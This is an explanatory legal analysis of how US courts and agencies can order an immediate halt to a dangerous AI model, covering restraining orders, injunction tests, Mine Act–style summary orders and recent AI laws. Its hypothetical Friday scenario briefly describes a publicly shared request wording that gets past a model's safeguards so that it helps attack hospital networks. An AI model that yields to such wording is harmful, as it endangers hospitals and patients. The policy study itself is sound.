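# Court injunctions and immediate agency orders as ways to stop dangerous AI

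## What are the two ways a government can stop an AI system fast?

A government that wants to stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system within hours has two options. An agency or an attorney general can ask a judge to order the halt, or an agency can order it directly, with any hearing or court review coming afterwards. US officials have used both methods for decades in fields such as environmental and securities law. AI is a newer target. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models.

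The companies most likely to receive such an order are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Customers usually reach these models over the internet, and the models run on computers that the developer owns or rents, so a willing company can switch one off fairly easily. It is harder to decide who may compel an unwilling company, what evidence is required, and whether the company can respond before the shutdown or only afterward.

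### One Friday evening

Suppose an outside testing laboratory calls an official at a federal agency at six o'clock on a Friday evening. It has found that a company's newest model, on sale since Tuesday, will help anyone attack hospital computer networks if they word the request a certain way. People are already sharing that wording on a web forum. The company knows about the finding but thinks the laboratory has exaggerated it, and declines to take the model down over the weekend. Nobody has come to harm yet, but the official wants the model off by midnight.

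To go through a court, the official first calls the government's lawyers. They need a legal claim, normally that the company is breaking or is about to break a law, because a judge cannot halt a product just because it is worrying. They draft a complaint, which opens the lawsuit, get a sworn statement from somebody who knows the facts, and look for a judge who is available that night. They ask the judge for a temporary restraining order (TRO), a short-term court order that keeps things as they are until the judge can hear both sides. If there is no time to bring in the company's lawyers, they ask for the TRO ex parte, which means the judge decides after hearing only one side, usually without notice to the other.

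Judges do not grant these orders freely. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues (2026) reprint in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies*, permits a TRO without notice only where sworn facts clearly show that immediate and irreparable injury will occur before the other side can answer. The applicant's lawyer must also certify in writing any efforts made to give notice and why the court should not require it. Irreparable harm is harm that money or a later judgment could not put right. Deaths in a hospital would be an easier case than the two everyday examples that the law professor Suzanne Goldberg gives in an explainer on such orders (Goldberg (2025), in *Temporary Blocks*): a former employee about to publish a firm's trade secrets, and a neighbour about to fell a rare old tree on someone else's land.

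A TRO granted without notice lasts at most 14 days, unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to a longer period. To keep the model off for longer, the government needs a preliminary injunction, which a judge issues after notice to the other side and which lasts while the court decides the case. Goldberg explains that the judge considers whether the party asking is likely to win, how much each side stands to suffer, and where the public interest lies. Most lawsuits never get this kind of early relief because courts prefer to wait for the full evidence. A company that disobeys an order risks being held in contempt, which allows the court to punish it or pressure it to comply.

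On the agency route, an official must first find a statutory provision that lets the agency halt this sort of activity on this sort of finding, because an agency has only the powers that the legislature gave it. If there is one, the agency's head writes down what the agency knows and why it meets the statutory test, signs the order and has it delivered to the company. No judge reads it first. Lawyers call this a summary order, meaning an agency order that takes effect before the person it binds has had a hearing. LSU Law's *Emergency Decisionmaking*, a short teaching note, describes this arrangement as "action first, review later". The company must switch the model off first and contest the order later, often before the agency and then in court. The court's examination of whether the order was lawful is called judicial review.

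If no statute covers the case, an agency cannot order the company to stop, however grave the danger. The government may still be able to get a court injunction if its lawyers find a more general law that the company's conduct breaks, but they will have to persuade a judge that the law applies.

### What a halt can cover

Whoever issues the order has to decide whether it should stop training, internal use or public access. Stopping training, the process that produces the model, affects no customers because the model is not yet on sale, and it makes sense where officials fear what the finished model could do. Developers also use models internally, sometimes well before release, and a model could do harm from inside the company, for instance by breaking into other organisations' systems while carrying out a task. An order that covered only public access would not reduce that risk. In the Friday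 case, public access is the right target because the danger comes from requests from the public.

Officials can also order something narrower than a shutdown of the whole model. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would allow a full or partial halt on development, deployment or internal use, and would let the government define the restriction by person, purpose or channel of access. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill from the same month, lists milder steps such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, suspending particular accounts, or moving users to an earlier version. These steps matter because a sudden halt can itself do damage, for example by disrupting a hospital that relies on the model for scheduling.

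A narrow order works only if the company can carry it out narrowly. The June 2026 order named only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). It disabled both models for every customer, which Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described as the order's net effect. Orders against a single capability are difficult for a different reason. Companies block dangerous capabilities with safeguards that detect and refuse certain requests, and in the Friday case those safeguards failed. An order to block attacks on hospitals would require the company to do by midnight what it had already tried and failed to do. The official might have to choose between a narrow order that does not work and a broad one that cuts off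 many harmless users.

Halting a model also doesn't destroy it. The company can keep the model's files and start serving it again later, and the Kill Switch bill would require the company to preserve those files. A mistaken halt still loses the company money and customers, and it may hurt people who relied on the service.

All of this assumes that the company still holds the only copies of the model. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that make it up, and Rozenshtein notes that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. When a company offers a model over the internet, the weights stay on its servers, so one order to the company reaches every user. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download. They can later take down the download page, voluntarily or under an order from a court or agency, but the copies already on other people's machines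 will keep working.

The trouble is legal as well as technical. Under Rule 65, an injunction or restraining order binds only the parties to the case, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and others acting in concert with them, and only if they have actual notice of it. It would not bind a student in another country who downloaded the weights last month. An agency order would do little to close this gap. The FRONTIER bill would extend an order to modified versions of a halted model, including versions fine-tuned (trained further on new data) or merged with another model. But the order would bind much the same people as under Rule 65: the developer, its affiliates and successors, and those who knowingly act in concert with them. It would not bind an independent downloader. For a model with public weights, a fast halt is therefore most useful before release. Once weights have been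 released or stolen, officials can slow the spread of copies, and perhaps proceed against large hosting companies one at a time, but they cannot recall the model.

### Before the halt or after it

For a model that a company still controls, the choice between the two routes depends on whether a neutral person should decide before or after the model is stopped. On the court route, a judge with no stake in the matter must rule first, so the danger continues if the judge is slow or wrongly unconvinced. On the agency route, the model stops first and the neutral decision follows, so any delay or error harms the company and its customers instead. A government's choice of route is therefore partly a decision about who should bear the risk of a mistake during the first few days.

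The ex parte TRO blurs this distinction somewhat. A judge can grant one without hearing the company, which then gets to answer only after the halt, as it would with a summary order. But the court route still requires an outsider to read the government's evidence and decide whether to refuse. How much protection that gives depends on how well a judge can challenge a technical claim at short notice after hearing only one side.

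US constitutional law generally favors deciding a case before acting on it. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth Amendment places the same limit on the states. Companies can invoke both. According to the legal publisher Justia's *Procedural Due Process Civil*, these procedural rules are meant to prevent mistaken or unjustified deprivations, and their core requirements are notice and a hearing before an impartial tribunal. A summary order postpones the hearing, so it needs a justification, usually an emergency.

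The US Supreme Court accepted that justification in *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908). In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold storage warehouse, saying that the meat had gone bad and that they meant to destroy it. The company replied that the poultry was wholesome and that it had a right to a hearing first. Its lawyer reasonably argued that there was no emergency, because the poultry would keep in cold storage. The Court nevertheless ruled that the city could seize and destroy unfit food without a prior hearing, because of the danger to people who might eat it. But the inspectors' finding, which the Court called ex parte (made without hearing the other side), did not settle whether the food was unfit. The owner could sue afterwards, and the officials would then have to convince a jury that the food had been bad.

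When the company refused to hand over the barrels, the inspectors stopped its entire business, letting nothing into or out of the warehouse. The company's lawyer chose not to press this point, so the Court did not have to rule on it, but the Court remarked in its opinion that the stoppage seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". The remark suggests that an emergency that justifies acting against a dangerous thing does not automatically justify shutting down everything around it, which an official drafting a broad halt on an AI company should keep in mind.

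In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the US Supreme Court upheld a federal law that let the Secretary of the Interior order a strip mine to stop work immediately. The Court held that the government may act without a prior hearing where swift action is necessary to protect public health and safety. It also gave weight to the law's safeguards. The criteria for an order were specific enough to limit officials' discretion, and a mine operator could get a prompt hearing afterwards and then go to court. A lower court had cut the Secretary's deadline for answering requests for temporary relief from five days to 24 hours. The justices restored the five days Congress had set because they found no evidence that this was generally unreasonable or that a shorter deadline was feasible.

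So the Constitution does not rule out the agency route for AI, provided that a statute grants the power and a real hearing soon follows the order. It is less certain how far the old cases apply here. An inspector can smell bad poultry or walk around a mine, but judging whether a model is about to cause serious harm often depends on tests that experts read differently, as the company and the laboratory do in the Friday case. The more doubtful the finding, the more useful a hearing before the order might have been.

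### Speed, expertise and legitimacy

Speed, one of three measures used here to compare the routes, is the time from when officials learn of a danger to when the system stops. It includes the time needed to decide, the hours lawyers spend drafting, and the time the company takes to comply. An agency that can sign an order in ten minutes is not fast if it needs three weeks to assemble the finding required by its statute.

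Expertise means the decision-maker's ability to tell whether a model is dangerous and how much of it has to stop. It depends partly on technical training and partly on access to test results and the company's own records, without which even a very able engineer can judge little.

Legitimacy is the hardest to define. It depends on whether the person who orders the halt has clear legal authority, applies a standard that was already public, gives reasons, and answers to somebody who can reverse the decision. It matters most to those the decision goes against. On the day it switched its models off, Anthropic said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but objected that this order had not come through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

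## How does an agency get a court to order an immediate halt?

A court orders a halt as an early step in a lawsuit, so the government must be ready to sue before it can ask for one. The Justice Department files these lawsuits for most federal agencies. A few agencies, such as the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which handles disputes between employers and unions, use their own lawyers, and state attorneys general file for themselves.

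### From complaint to contempt

Someone at the agency first has to approve the lawsuit, which can take longer than writing it. At the National Labor Relations Board, a regional director investigates, a specialist branch and the general counsel review the request, and then the Board votes. According to a *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney ex rel. NLRB* (2024), the Board received almost 20,000 charges of unfair labor practices in 2023 and authorized only 14 requests for an injunction. An agency that expected AI emergencies could give one official the power to approve these lawsuits.

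The lawyers then file the complaint and the request for a TRO, usually with a motion for a preliminary injunction. In the Friday case, the best person to swear to the facts would be the engineer who ran the laboratory's tests and can attach the model's replies. The official who heard about the tests by phone would be a much weaker witness.

They also have to decide whether to warn the company. Rule 65 makes an ex parte order hard to justify in the Friday case, because the company already knows about the finding and presumably has a lawyer who can be reached. A judge might insist on hearing both sides that evening. The government would have a better argument for secrecy if it had reason to think a warning would lead the company to publish the model's weights. American law has long restricted one-sided orders, and Dorr and Traphagen's *Federal Ex Parte Temporary Relief* notes that a statute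 prohibited ex parte injunctions for nearly the first century of the federal courts. A judge who hears only one side also depends on that side's honesty, which was the problem in *SEC v. Digital Licensing*, a securities case from 2023.

Judges can act quickly when they have to. Goldberg describes a federal court that granted several states a temporary restraining order against a presidential order two days after they asked, and mentions another court order issued in the middle of the night.

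Rule 65, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, also requires a TRO without notice to give the date and hour it was issued, describe the injury, and explain why the injury is irreparable and why the judge acted without notice. Every restraining order or injunction must state its terms specifically and describe the forbidden acts without referring to another document. So the judge could not forbid "the conduct described in the laboratory's report". Somebody has to write down, that night, which versions of the model the company must switch off and for which users. If the order leaves this unclear, the government will find it harder to have the company held in contempt.

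A private party that wants such an order normally has to put up security, which is money to compensate the other side if the order proves wrongful. The federal government and its agencies are exempt. This removes a possible source of delay, but a developer that loses two weeks' sales to a mistaken halt then has no security to claim against. The exemption does not list states, but the judge decides how much security is proper.

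The company can receive notice of the order "by personal service or otherwise", so an email to its lawyers may be enough to bind it. For good cause, the court can extend the order's 14-day limit by up to 14 more days. The court must hold the preliminary injunction hearing at the earliest possible time, ahead of almost all its other business. If the government does not pursue its request at that hearing, the court must lift the order. The company can ask the judge to lift or change the order on two days' notice to the government, or less if the judge allows.

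The hearing can resemble a short trial, with evidence from both sides. The losing side can appeal immediately, but appeals over TROs are unusual, as Goldberg explains. A government lawyer who is denied a TRO will therefore usually have to return with better evidence or wait for the hearing. If the company ignores an order, the government asks the judge to find it in contempt. The judge can then fine the company for each day it keeps the model running and, in an extreme case, jail executives until they comply.

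### How likely the harm must be

The US Supreme Court set out the modern test for a preliminary injunction in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). The applicant must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship between the two sides favors it, and that the order is in the public interest.

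Environmental groups had sued the Navy over its use of sonar in training exercises off southern California, which they said injured whales and dolphins. The Navy replied that nobody had documented such an injury there in 40 years. The lower courts restricted the sonar, and the appeals court held that a plaintiff with a strong legal case needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court called that standard too lenient. It added that even likely harm to the animals would not outweigh the Navy's need to train crews to find enemy submarines, and it threw out the two restrictions the Navy had challenged.

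This is awkward for a government that fears an unlikely disaster. Suppose the laboratory in the Friday case thinks there is one chance in twenty that somebody will use the model to cause deaths in a hospital within a month. Many people would want the model shut off at that level of risk, but on a plain reading of *Winter* the judge should refuse, because a five percent chance is only a possibility. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that a plaintiff who is very likely to win should be able to get an injunction on a lower likelihood of harm. Her approach would suit AI cases better, at least where the legal claim is strong.

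The government's lawyers could try to describe the harm as break-ins at hospitals rather than the death of a patient. Even if nobody can say that a patient will die, break-ins are probably coming, because people are already sharing the wording that defeats the model's safeguards. The lawyers' argument would be much weaker for a model that is still in training.

They could also draw on the *Winter* opinion. The Court thought it relevant that the Navy was not starting a new type of activity with completely unknown effects. A new AI model arguably fits that description, but the Court was discussing an environmental law that exists to produce information about such effects, and a judge could limit the remark to that setting. The Court also accepted senior naval officers' sworn predictions of how the restrictions would affect training. Officials who wanted a halt on national security grounds would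 surely ask for the same deference. But a judge may be slower to defer to officials who want an order against a private company, because deference in *Winter* protected the military's own activities from a court order.

The last two factors favor a narrow request. One restriction required the Navy to shut down its sonar if crews saw a marine mammal within 2,200 yards, rather than the 200 yards the Navy had agreed to. The justices calculated that this made the shutdown zone more than 100 times larger, and criticized the lower courts for understating the burden. A judge considering an AI halt would likewise want to know how many harmless users would lose access, and why suspending some accounts would not be enough.

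### The agency's word after *Starbucks*

Some courts used to apply an easier test when the NLRB asked for an injunction. The Board decides labor cases itself, but slowly. In 2021, it took an average of 286 days to get from a complaint to a decision or settlement before an administrative law judge inside the agency, and another 305 days to reach a final order. The law therefore lets the Board ask a federal court for an injunction in the meantime, which the court can grant if it finds it "just and proper". The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which includes Tennessee, asked only whether there was reasonable cause to believe the employer had broken the law and whether an injunction was just and proper. To show reasonable cause, the Board needed a legal theory that was "substantial and not frivolous" and facts consistent with it.

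The Board won an injunction on this basis after Starbucks fired seven workers in Memphis who were organizing a union. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled for Starbucks. All nine justices agreed that the *Winter* test applied, because nothing in the statute's text showed that Congress wanted a different one. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that it was hard to imagine how the Board could lose under the easier test. The majority also refused to defer to the Board's early view of the case, calling it a "convenient litigating position". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have kept some deference, because Congress made the Board mainly responsible for deciding labor disputes and because the Board screens its requests strictly.

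It isn't clear that the easier test made much difference to results. SCOTUSblog, which covers the Supreme Court, reported that it led to injunctions practically whenever the Board asked. But the *Harvard Law Review* comment cites figures showing that courts using the easier test denied nearly half of the Board's requests, while courts using the four factors denied around 30 percent. The two groups of courts heard different cases, so these figures do not prove that the easier test hurt the Board, but they make it hard to believe that the Board won automatically.

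For an agency that wants to stop an AI model, losing judges' deference may matter more than losing the easier test. A judge would treat the agency's finding that the model is dangerous as one party's evidence and weigh it against the company's. The comment argues that courts can still defer once an administrative law judge has ruled. Such a ruling existed in 10 of the 31 NLRB injunction requests that courts decided on the merits from 2019 to 2023, but no agency will have one when it needs an immediate halt.

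Congress can write a different test into a statute. The Federal Trade Commission Act, for example, requires courts to weigh the equities and consider the Commission's likelihood of success, but does not mention irreparable harm.

### Two days in Minnesota

In July 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal judge in Minnesota for a temporary restraining order (TRO) to stop the state from enforcing a law. The judge had two days to decide. xAI had to meet the same kind of test that a government would face if it asked a court to halt a model.

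The Minnesota law bans AI tools that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people. The governor signed it on May 7, and it was due to take effect on August 1. xAI sued on July 27 and asked for a temporary restraining order on July 29. Two days later, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026) argued that xAI had created its own emergency by waiting, since it could have sued in May, as the challengers of another Minnesota law had done. The memorandum also argued that lost money is not irreparable harm, and that xAI had supported its claims with only one sworn statement, which lacked concrete detail.

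Judge Donovan Frank denied the TRO that same day in a two-page order, *X.AI LLC v. Keith Ellison* (2026). He wrote that a delay of nearly three months suggested that the harm was not immediate. With so little time, he decided on that ground, the simplest available, and did not address whether the law is constitutional. He had asked the two sides to agree on a way to keep things as they were until he could hear the case on a regular schedule. When they could not, he set a hearing for August 19.

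On September 4 he also denied a preliminary injunction, finding that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). Thirty-seven days after xAI's request, he still had not decided whether the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026). A developer facing a halt might raise the same question by arguing that its model's output is speech. xAI had already altered its Grok system in the state by the time of the ruling, according to Ticong's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (2026).

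An agency should expect a judge to consider the agency's delays in the same way. If officials negotiate with a developer for six weeks and then ask for a TRO, the company's lawyers will point to those six weeks. That risk could discourage officials from trying persuasion first.

xAI had already lost a similar request in California in March 2026, over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. There the judge saw a "distinct possibility" that the company would win but not a likelihood, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals" concerning the AI industry. A government witness who described what AI models in general might do, without test results for the model in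 question, would risk the same answer.

Both states had a considerable advantage because each legislature had passed a law on the exact subject. In Minnesota, only one of the 198 lawmakers who voted was against it.

### Finding a law that the company is breaking

The main obstacle to getting a court order against a dangerous AI model is that the government may have no law to enforce against it. Without one, the government cannot show that it is likely to win. Few laws prohibit a company from offering a dangerous model, and the leading state laws on frontier AI mostly deal with disclosure.

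The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires frontier developers with revenues above $500 million a year to publish a safety framework, and it punishes materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Its closest thing to a ban is the requirement that developers follow their own frameworks, so a developer breaks the law if it promises not to release a model with certain abilities until it has certain safeguards and then releases it without them. But the only remedy SB 53 gives the state for this is a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the attorney general has to sue for. Safety staff can seek an injunction under SB 53 if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a danger. They need to show only "reasonable cause" to believe a violation has occurred, much like the test that the NLRB can no longer use.

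SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact. The attorney general could therefore seek an injunction under California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices, by arguing that breaking SB 53 is one. That would not help much in the Friday case, which may fall outside SB 53. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but in the Friday case people are directing the attacks. SB 53 might not even require the company to report the problem.

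New York came closer to giving its courts a prohibition to enforce. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, prohibited releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025). PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that the attorney general could seek injunctions as well as penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. A judge could have ordered such a model off the market.

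Before the original article took effect, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed it and replaced it with duties much like California's, including a duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can now sue over failures to report and false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. None of the new duties forbids releasing a model on the ground that it is dangerous.

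Even if a court can issue an injunction under a disclosure law, it will probably order only disclosure. The environmental groups in *Winter* claimed that the Navy had to write an environmental impact statement. The Supreme Court pointed out that this was not a claim that the Navy had to stop using sonar, and suggested an order to prepare the statement instead. By the same reasoning, a developer that fails to publish a safety report should expect an order to publish one.

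General consumer law is another possibility. New York's attorney general must usually warn a business and give it ten days to respond before suing it for deceptive practices. Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment* notes an exception where the attorney general seeks preliminary relief and finds that a warning would not be in the public interest. If the company in the Friday case knows about the laboratory's finding but is still telling customers that its model refuses to help hackers, the state has a plausible claim of deception. The judge might still require the company only to correct what it tells customers.

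California's SB 1047 would have removed much of this difficulty. The final bill prohibited developers from making a covered model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties. It also allowed the attorney general to seek an injunction and required developers to build in the ability to shut a model down fully. The express injunction power would have mattered in California's own courts. When a government enforces a law that provides for injunctions and shows that it will probably win, those courts generally presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, contains neither the prohibition nor the attorney general's power to seek an injunction.

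## How can an agency's own order bind a company at once?

An agency can order a halt without first going to a judge if a statute gives it that power. Federal mine inspectors have worked under such a statute for decades, and it provides for nearly every feature a summary order can have.

### The parts of an order

Section 107(a) of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 (the Mine Act), which appears in the U.S. Code's *Mineral Lands and Mining*, lets any authorized representative of the Secretary of Labor, in practice an inspector from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), order a mine operator to withdraw people from a dangerous area. The inspector must first find an "imminent danger", meaning a condition or practice that "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm" before anyone can correct it. The order covers as much of the mine as the inspector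 determines is dangerous and applies to everyone there except a few people, such as those needed for repairs.

The order must describe the area and the dangerous conditions in detail. The inspector signs it and promptly gives it to the operator, which lawyers call service. In February 1990, for example, an inspector at the Golden Eagle Mine used a hand-held detector and found more than 9.9 percent methane behind a line of ventilation walls. Methane can explode at concentrations between about 5 and 15 percent. The order listed the reading, its location and the size of the area behind the walls, and required everyone underground to leave the mine. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC), an independent body that hears disputes under the Mine Act, later reprinted the order.

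*Imminent danger*, by Eiter, Hrica and Willmer, explains that an inspector may give the order orally and write it down afterwards. Serving the order can then take a few seconds, because the inspector is standing next to the foreman. An AI regulator would probably have to send its order to an office, so it would help if the law required each developer to name someone who can receive an order at any hour.

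The order takes effect immediately. The operator has 30 days to apply to the Commission, which must offer a hearing "forthwith" and then confirm, change or cancel the order. The losing side can take the case to a federal appeals court. The order lasts until an inspector decides that the danger has passed, or until the Secretary, the Commission or a court lifts it.

### What a statute can leave out

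A statute could leave out the specific finding and let an agency order a halt whenever it thinks the public interest requires one. That power would be easy to use but harder to defend. A company could hardly show that an official was wrong about so vague a standard, and the Supreme Court upheld the strip-mining law in *Hodel* partly because of its specific criteria.

A precise test will exclude some real dangers. In FMSHRC's *MSHA v. Utah Power & Light* (1991), the Commission canceled an order against large diesel scoops whose drivers had serious blind spots, because MSHA had not shown that death or serious injury was impending. A hazard that might someday cause a bad accident was not enough. As with the *Winter* test for irreparable harm, the official in the Friday case would be more likely to pass than one worried about a model still in training.

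Congress wrote a slower procedure for dangers that are not yet imminent. Under section 107(b), an inspector may give notice of a condition that existing technology cannot fix, if nobody can offer reasonable assurance that continued mining will not lead to an imminent danger. The Secretary then investigates, hears from the operator and the miners, and offers a public hearing before ordering people out. A similar provision might suit an AI model with a dangerous ability that no known safeguard reliably blocks, but it would not stop anything within hours.

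If a statute does not make an agency's order take effect immediately, a company can postpone the order by contesting it. An ordinary citation from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most American workplaces other than mines, sets a deadline for fixing a hazard. If the employer contests the citation in good faith, the time allowed does not start to run until the case ends. Michaels (2010), then the head of OSHA, told Congress that these contests could last a decade or more. OSHA had found 33 contested cases between fiscal years 1999 and 2009 in which somebody died at the same site before the final order. The disputed hazard did not necessarily cause each death, but a workplace can stay dangerous while a case is pending.

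Omitting the later hearing from a statute carries the most legal risk, because the Constitution normally allows a halt without a prior hearing only if a real one follows soon. Omitting judicial review matters less, because the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law that governs how federal agencies act and how courts review them, usually fills that gap. But the APA does not give the company a new trial. The judge normally looks only at the evidence the agency had when it acted, which in an emergency may be a file the agency put together alone in an afternoon.

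Under a statute like the Mine Act, the agency's order has no expiry date, so the company must get it lifted. An expiry date would require the agency to return with better evidence or let the system restart. That seems better for AI, where the first finding may rest on one laboratory's tests and a few more days of testing could confirm or refute it.

### Why a company obeys

Federal agencies have no contempt power, so an official who signs an order cannot jail an executive for ignoring it. The statute has to give the company another reason to comply.

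An agency's order usually binds a company at once because the company can be fined for each day it disobeys. This works only if the fine is large compared with what the company earns by carrying on. A penalty of $1 million a day would do little to stop a developer whose model brings in $10 million a day. An agency's penalty policy can also weaken the fine. In 1990, OSHA could charge an employer up to $1,000 for each day that a hazard remained after the final deadline. But *Occupational Safety and Health Options*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, noted that OSHA's manual normally capped the total at ten times the daily amount. The fine therefore normally stopped growing after ten days.

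Criminal liability is more likely to worry the people who decide whether to comply. Under section 110 of the *Federal Mine Safety & Health Act of 1977* (1977), a mine operator who knowingly refuses to comply with a withdrawal order can be imprisoned for up to a year for a first offense. A prosecution takes months, so it cannot stop a model that night, but an executive's own lawyer will probably advise against risking one.

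Where a business needs a license to operate, as banks and airlines do, the agency can threaten to suspend that license, and customers and partners usually avoid a company that has lost its license. American law does not require frontier developers to hold a general operating license, so an AI regulator could not make this threat unless Congress created such a requirement.

If the company refuses to obey the order, the agency has to go to court. Section 108 of the Mine Act lets the Secretary ask a federal district court for an injunction or a temporary restraining order when an operator "fails or refuses to comply" with an order. Government lawyers then have to do much the same work as if they had gone to court first. The court can hold the company in contempt only after it issues its own order.

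The agency is still better off for having issued its own order. Disobeying the order is itself a violation, so the agency's lawyers don't need to find a violation of consumer or disclosure law. Any daily fines also keep growing while the judge decides. But the company can argue in court that the order was unlawful, unless the statute requires it to raise that argument elsewhere. After *Starbucks*, it can also argue that the government must satisfy the ordinary four-factor test for an injunction.

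A summary order therefore takes effect within minutes only if the company cooperates. Most large companies probably would, since openly defying a safety order would frighten their customers, investors and staff. But a developer might refuse if it was sure the agency was wrong or expected a rival to overtake it during the halt, so an agency should draft the court papers before it sends the order.

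### How a company can fight back

The simplest step is to ask the agency to reconsider. A mine operator can clear the methane and ask the inspector to end the order. A developer could patch its safeguards and ask the agency to run the laboratory's tests again. This may be the quickest way to end an order when the company can fix the problem. It is less likely to work when the company denies that there is a problem, because the same officials would have to admit a mistake.

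The company can also ask for a stay, which suspends the order while the challenge continues. Courts consider much the same factors as for a preliminary injunction, but here the company has to satisfy them, and its model stays off while the court decides. Lost sales alone may not be enough, as Minnesota's lawyers argued against xAI.

Congress can rule out stays. Under the Mine Act, neither the Commission nor the courts may grant temporary relief from an imminent danger order. This keeps a hurried judge from sending miners back into a dangerous tunnel, but a mistaken order also stands until the full hearing. The strip-mining law in *Hodel*, by contrast, did allow temporary relief. If Congress copied the Mine Act's ban for AI, it would need to make the hearing very fast, because a developer whose model had been off for many months would gain little from winning. Utah Power & Light contested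 its Mine Act order in 1990, lost before an administrative law judge, and won before the full Commission only on October 31, 1991.

A company that wants to go straight to court will usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. It has to show that the agency's action is final, meaning that the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences. A judge can then set the order aside if the agency exceeded its powers or acted arbitrarily, such as by ignoring evidence that the tests were faulty. The judge does not decide whether halting the model was the best choice. This gives the agency a considerable advantage over when it asks a court for an injunction and has to prove its case.

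Under the APA, an agency's own rules can require a company to appeal within the agency before suing only if the agency suspends its order during the appeal. To keep the order in force and still make the company appeal before it sues, the agency needs a statute that allows this.

Congress has given that help in several statutes. In *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a coal company could not ask a district court to block MSHA's enforcement in advance, because Congress meant such disputes to go first to the Commission and then to an appeals court. The federal toxic-waste law, which General Electric challenged unsuccessfully in *General Electric v. Jackson*, bars most suits over a cleanup order until the government goes to court. Under such a law, a company that wants an early court ruling may have to disobey the order and wait for the agency to sue, while its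 possible penalties grow. The AI bills in Congress have their own review clauses.

### Two inspectors in one department

MSHA and OSHA are both part of the Labor Department, but only MSHA's inspectors can order people out. Eiter and colleagues quote an MSHA order about a delivery driver who was walking near the edge of a shipping container, 10 feet 7 inches above the ground, with no fall protection. The inspector could order the driver down at once. If the truck had been at a warehouse instead, an OSHA inspector could only have warned the people there and asked the Secretary of Labor to go to court.

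Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (the OSH Act), as reproduced in OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, describes almost the same danger as the Mine Act. It covers conditions that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, or before OSHA's normal procedures could remove the danger. But it gives federal district courts the power to halt work. The inspector tells the workers and the employer about the danger and recommends that the Secretary seek a court order. The court then follows Rule 65, except that a temporary restraining order issued without notice lasts at most five days instead of the usual 14.

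If the Secretary arbitrarily refuses to go to court, workers at risk can ask a judge to make the Secretary do so, but this right has turned out to be narrow. Ramchandani-Raj's *Third Circuit Clarifies Availability of Emergency Relief Under OSHA* reports that employees of a meatpacking plant sued over what they considered an imminent danger, and that a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that workers cannot bring such a case once OSHA has finished its investigation.

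Congress nearly gave OSHA the same power as mine inspectors. The U.S. Supreme Court described this history in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), a case about workers who refused a dangerous task. The original House bill would have let the Secretary of Labor shut down all or part of a plant for up to five days. The Senate bill allowed 72 hours and required a regional director to agree. Senators then tightened it so that a Senate-confirmed official had to authorize the order and the employer had to receive the reasons beforehand. The House passed a different bill without any shutdown power, and the committee that reconciled the two bills dropped the Senate's shutdown provision.

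The opponents objected to letting officials severely disrupt a business without a judge's approval. Some also feared that unions or employers would pressure inspectors during a strike, which would damage the government's neutrality in labor disputes. Representative Dominick Daniels, the sponsor of the original House bill, said the fear of abuse was undocumented but gave up the power anyway. He argued that courts could act quickly enough and an efficient Secretary should be able to get an order "within a matter of minutes rather than hours".

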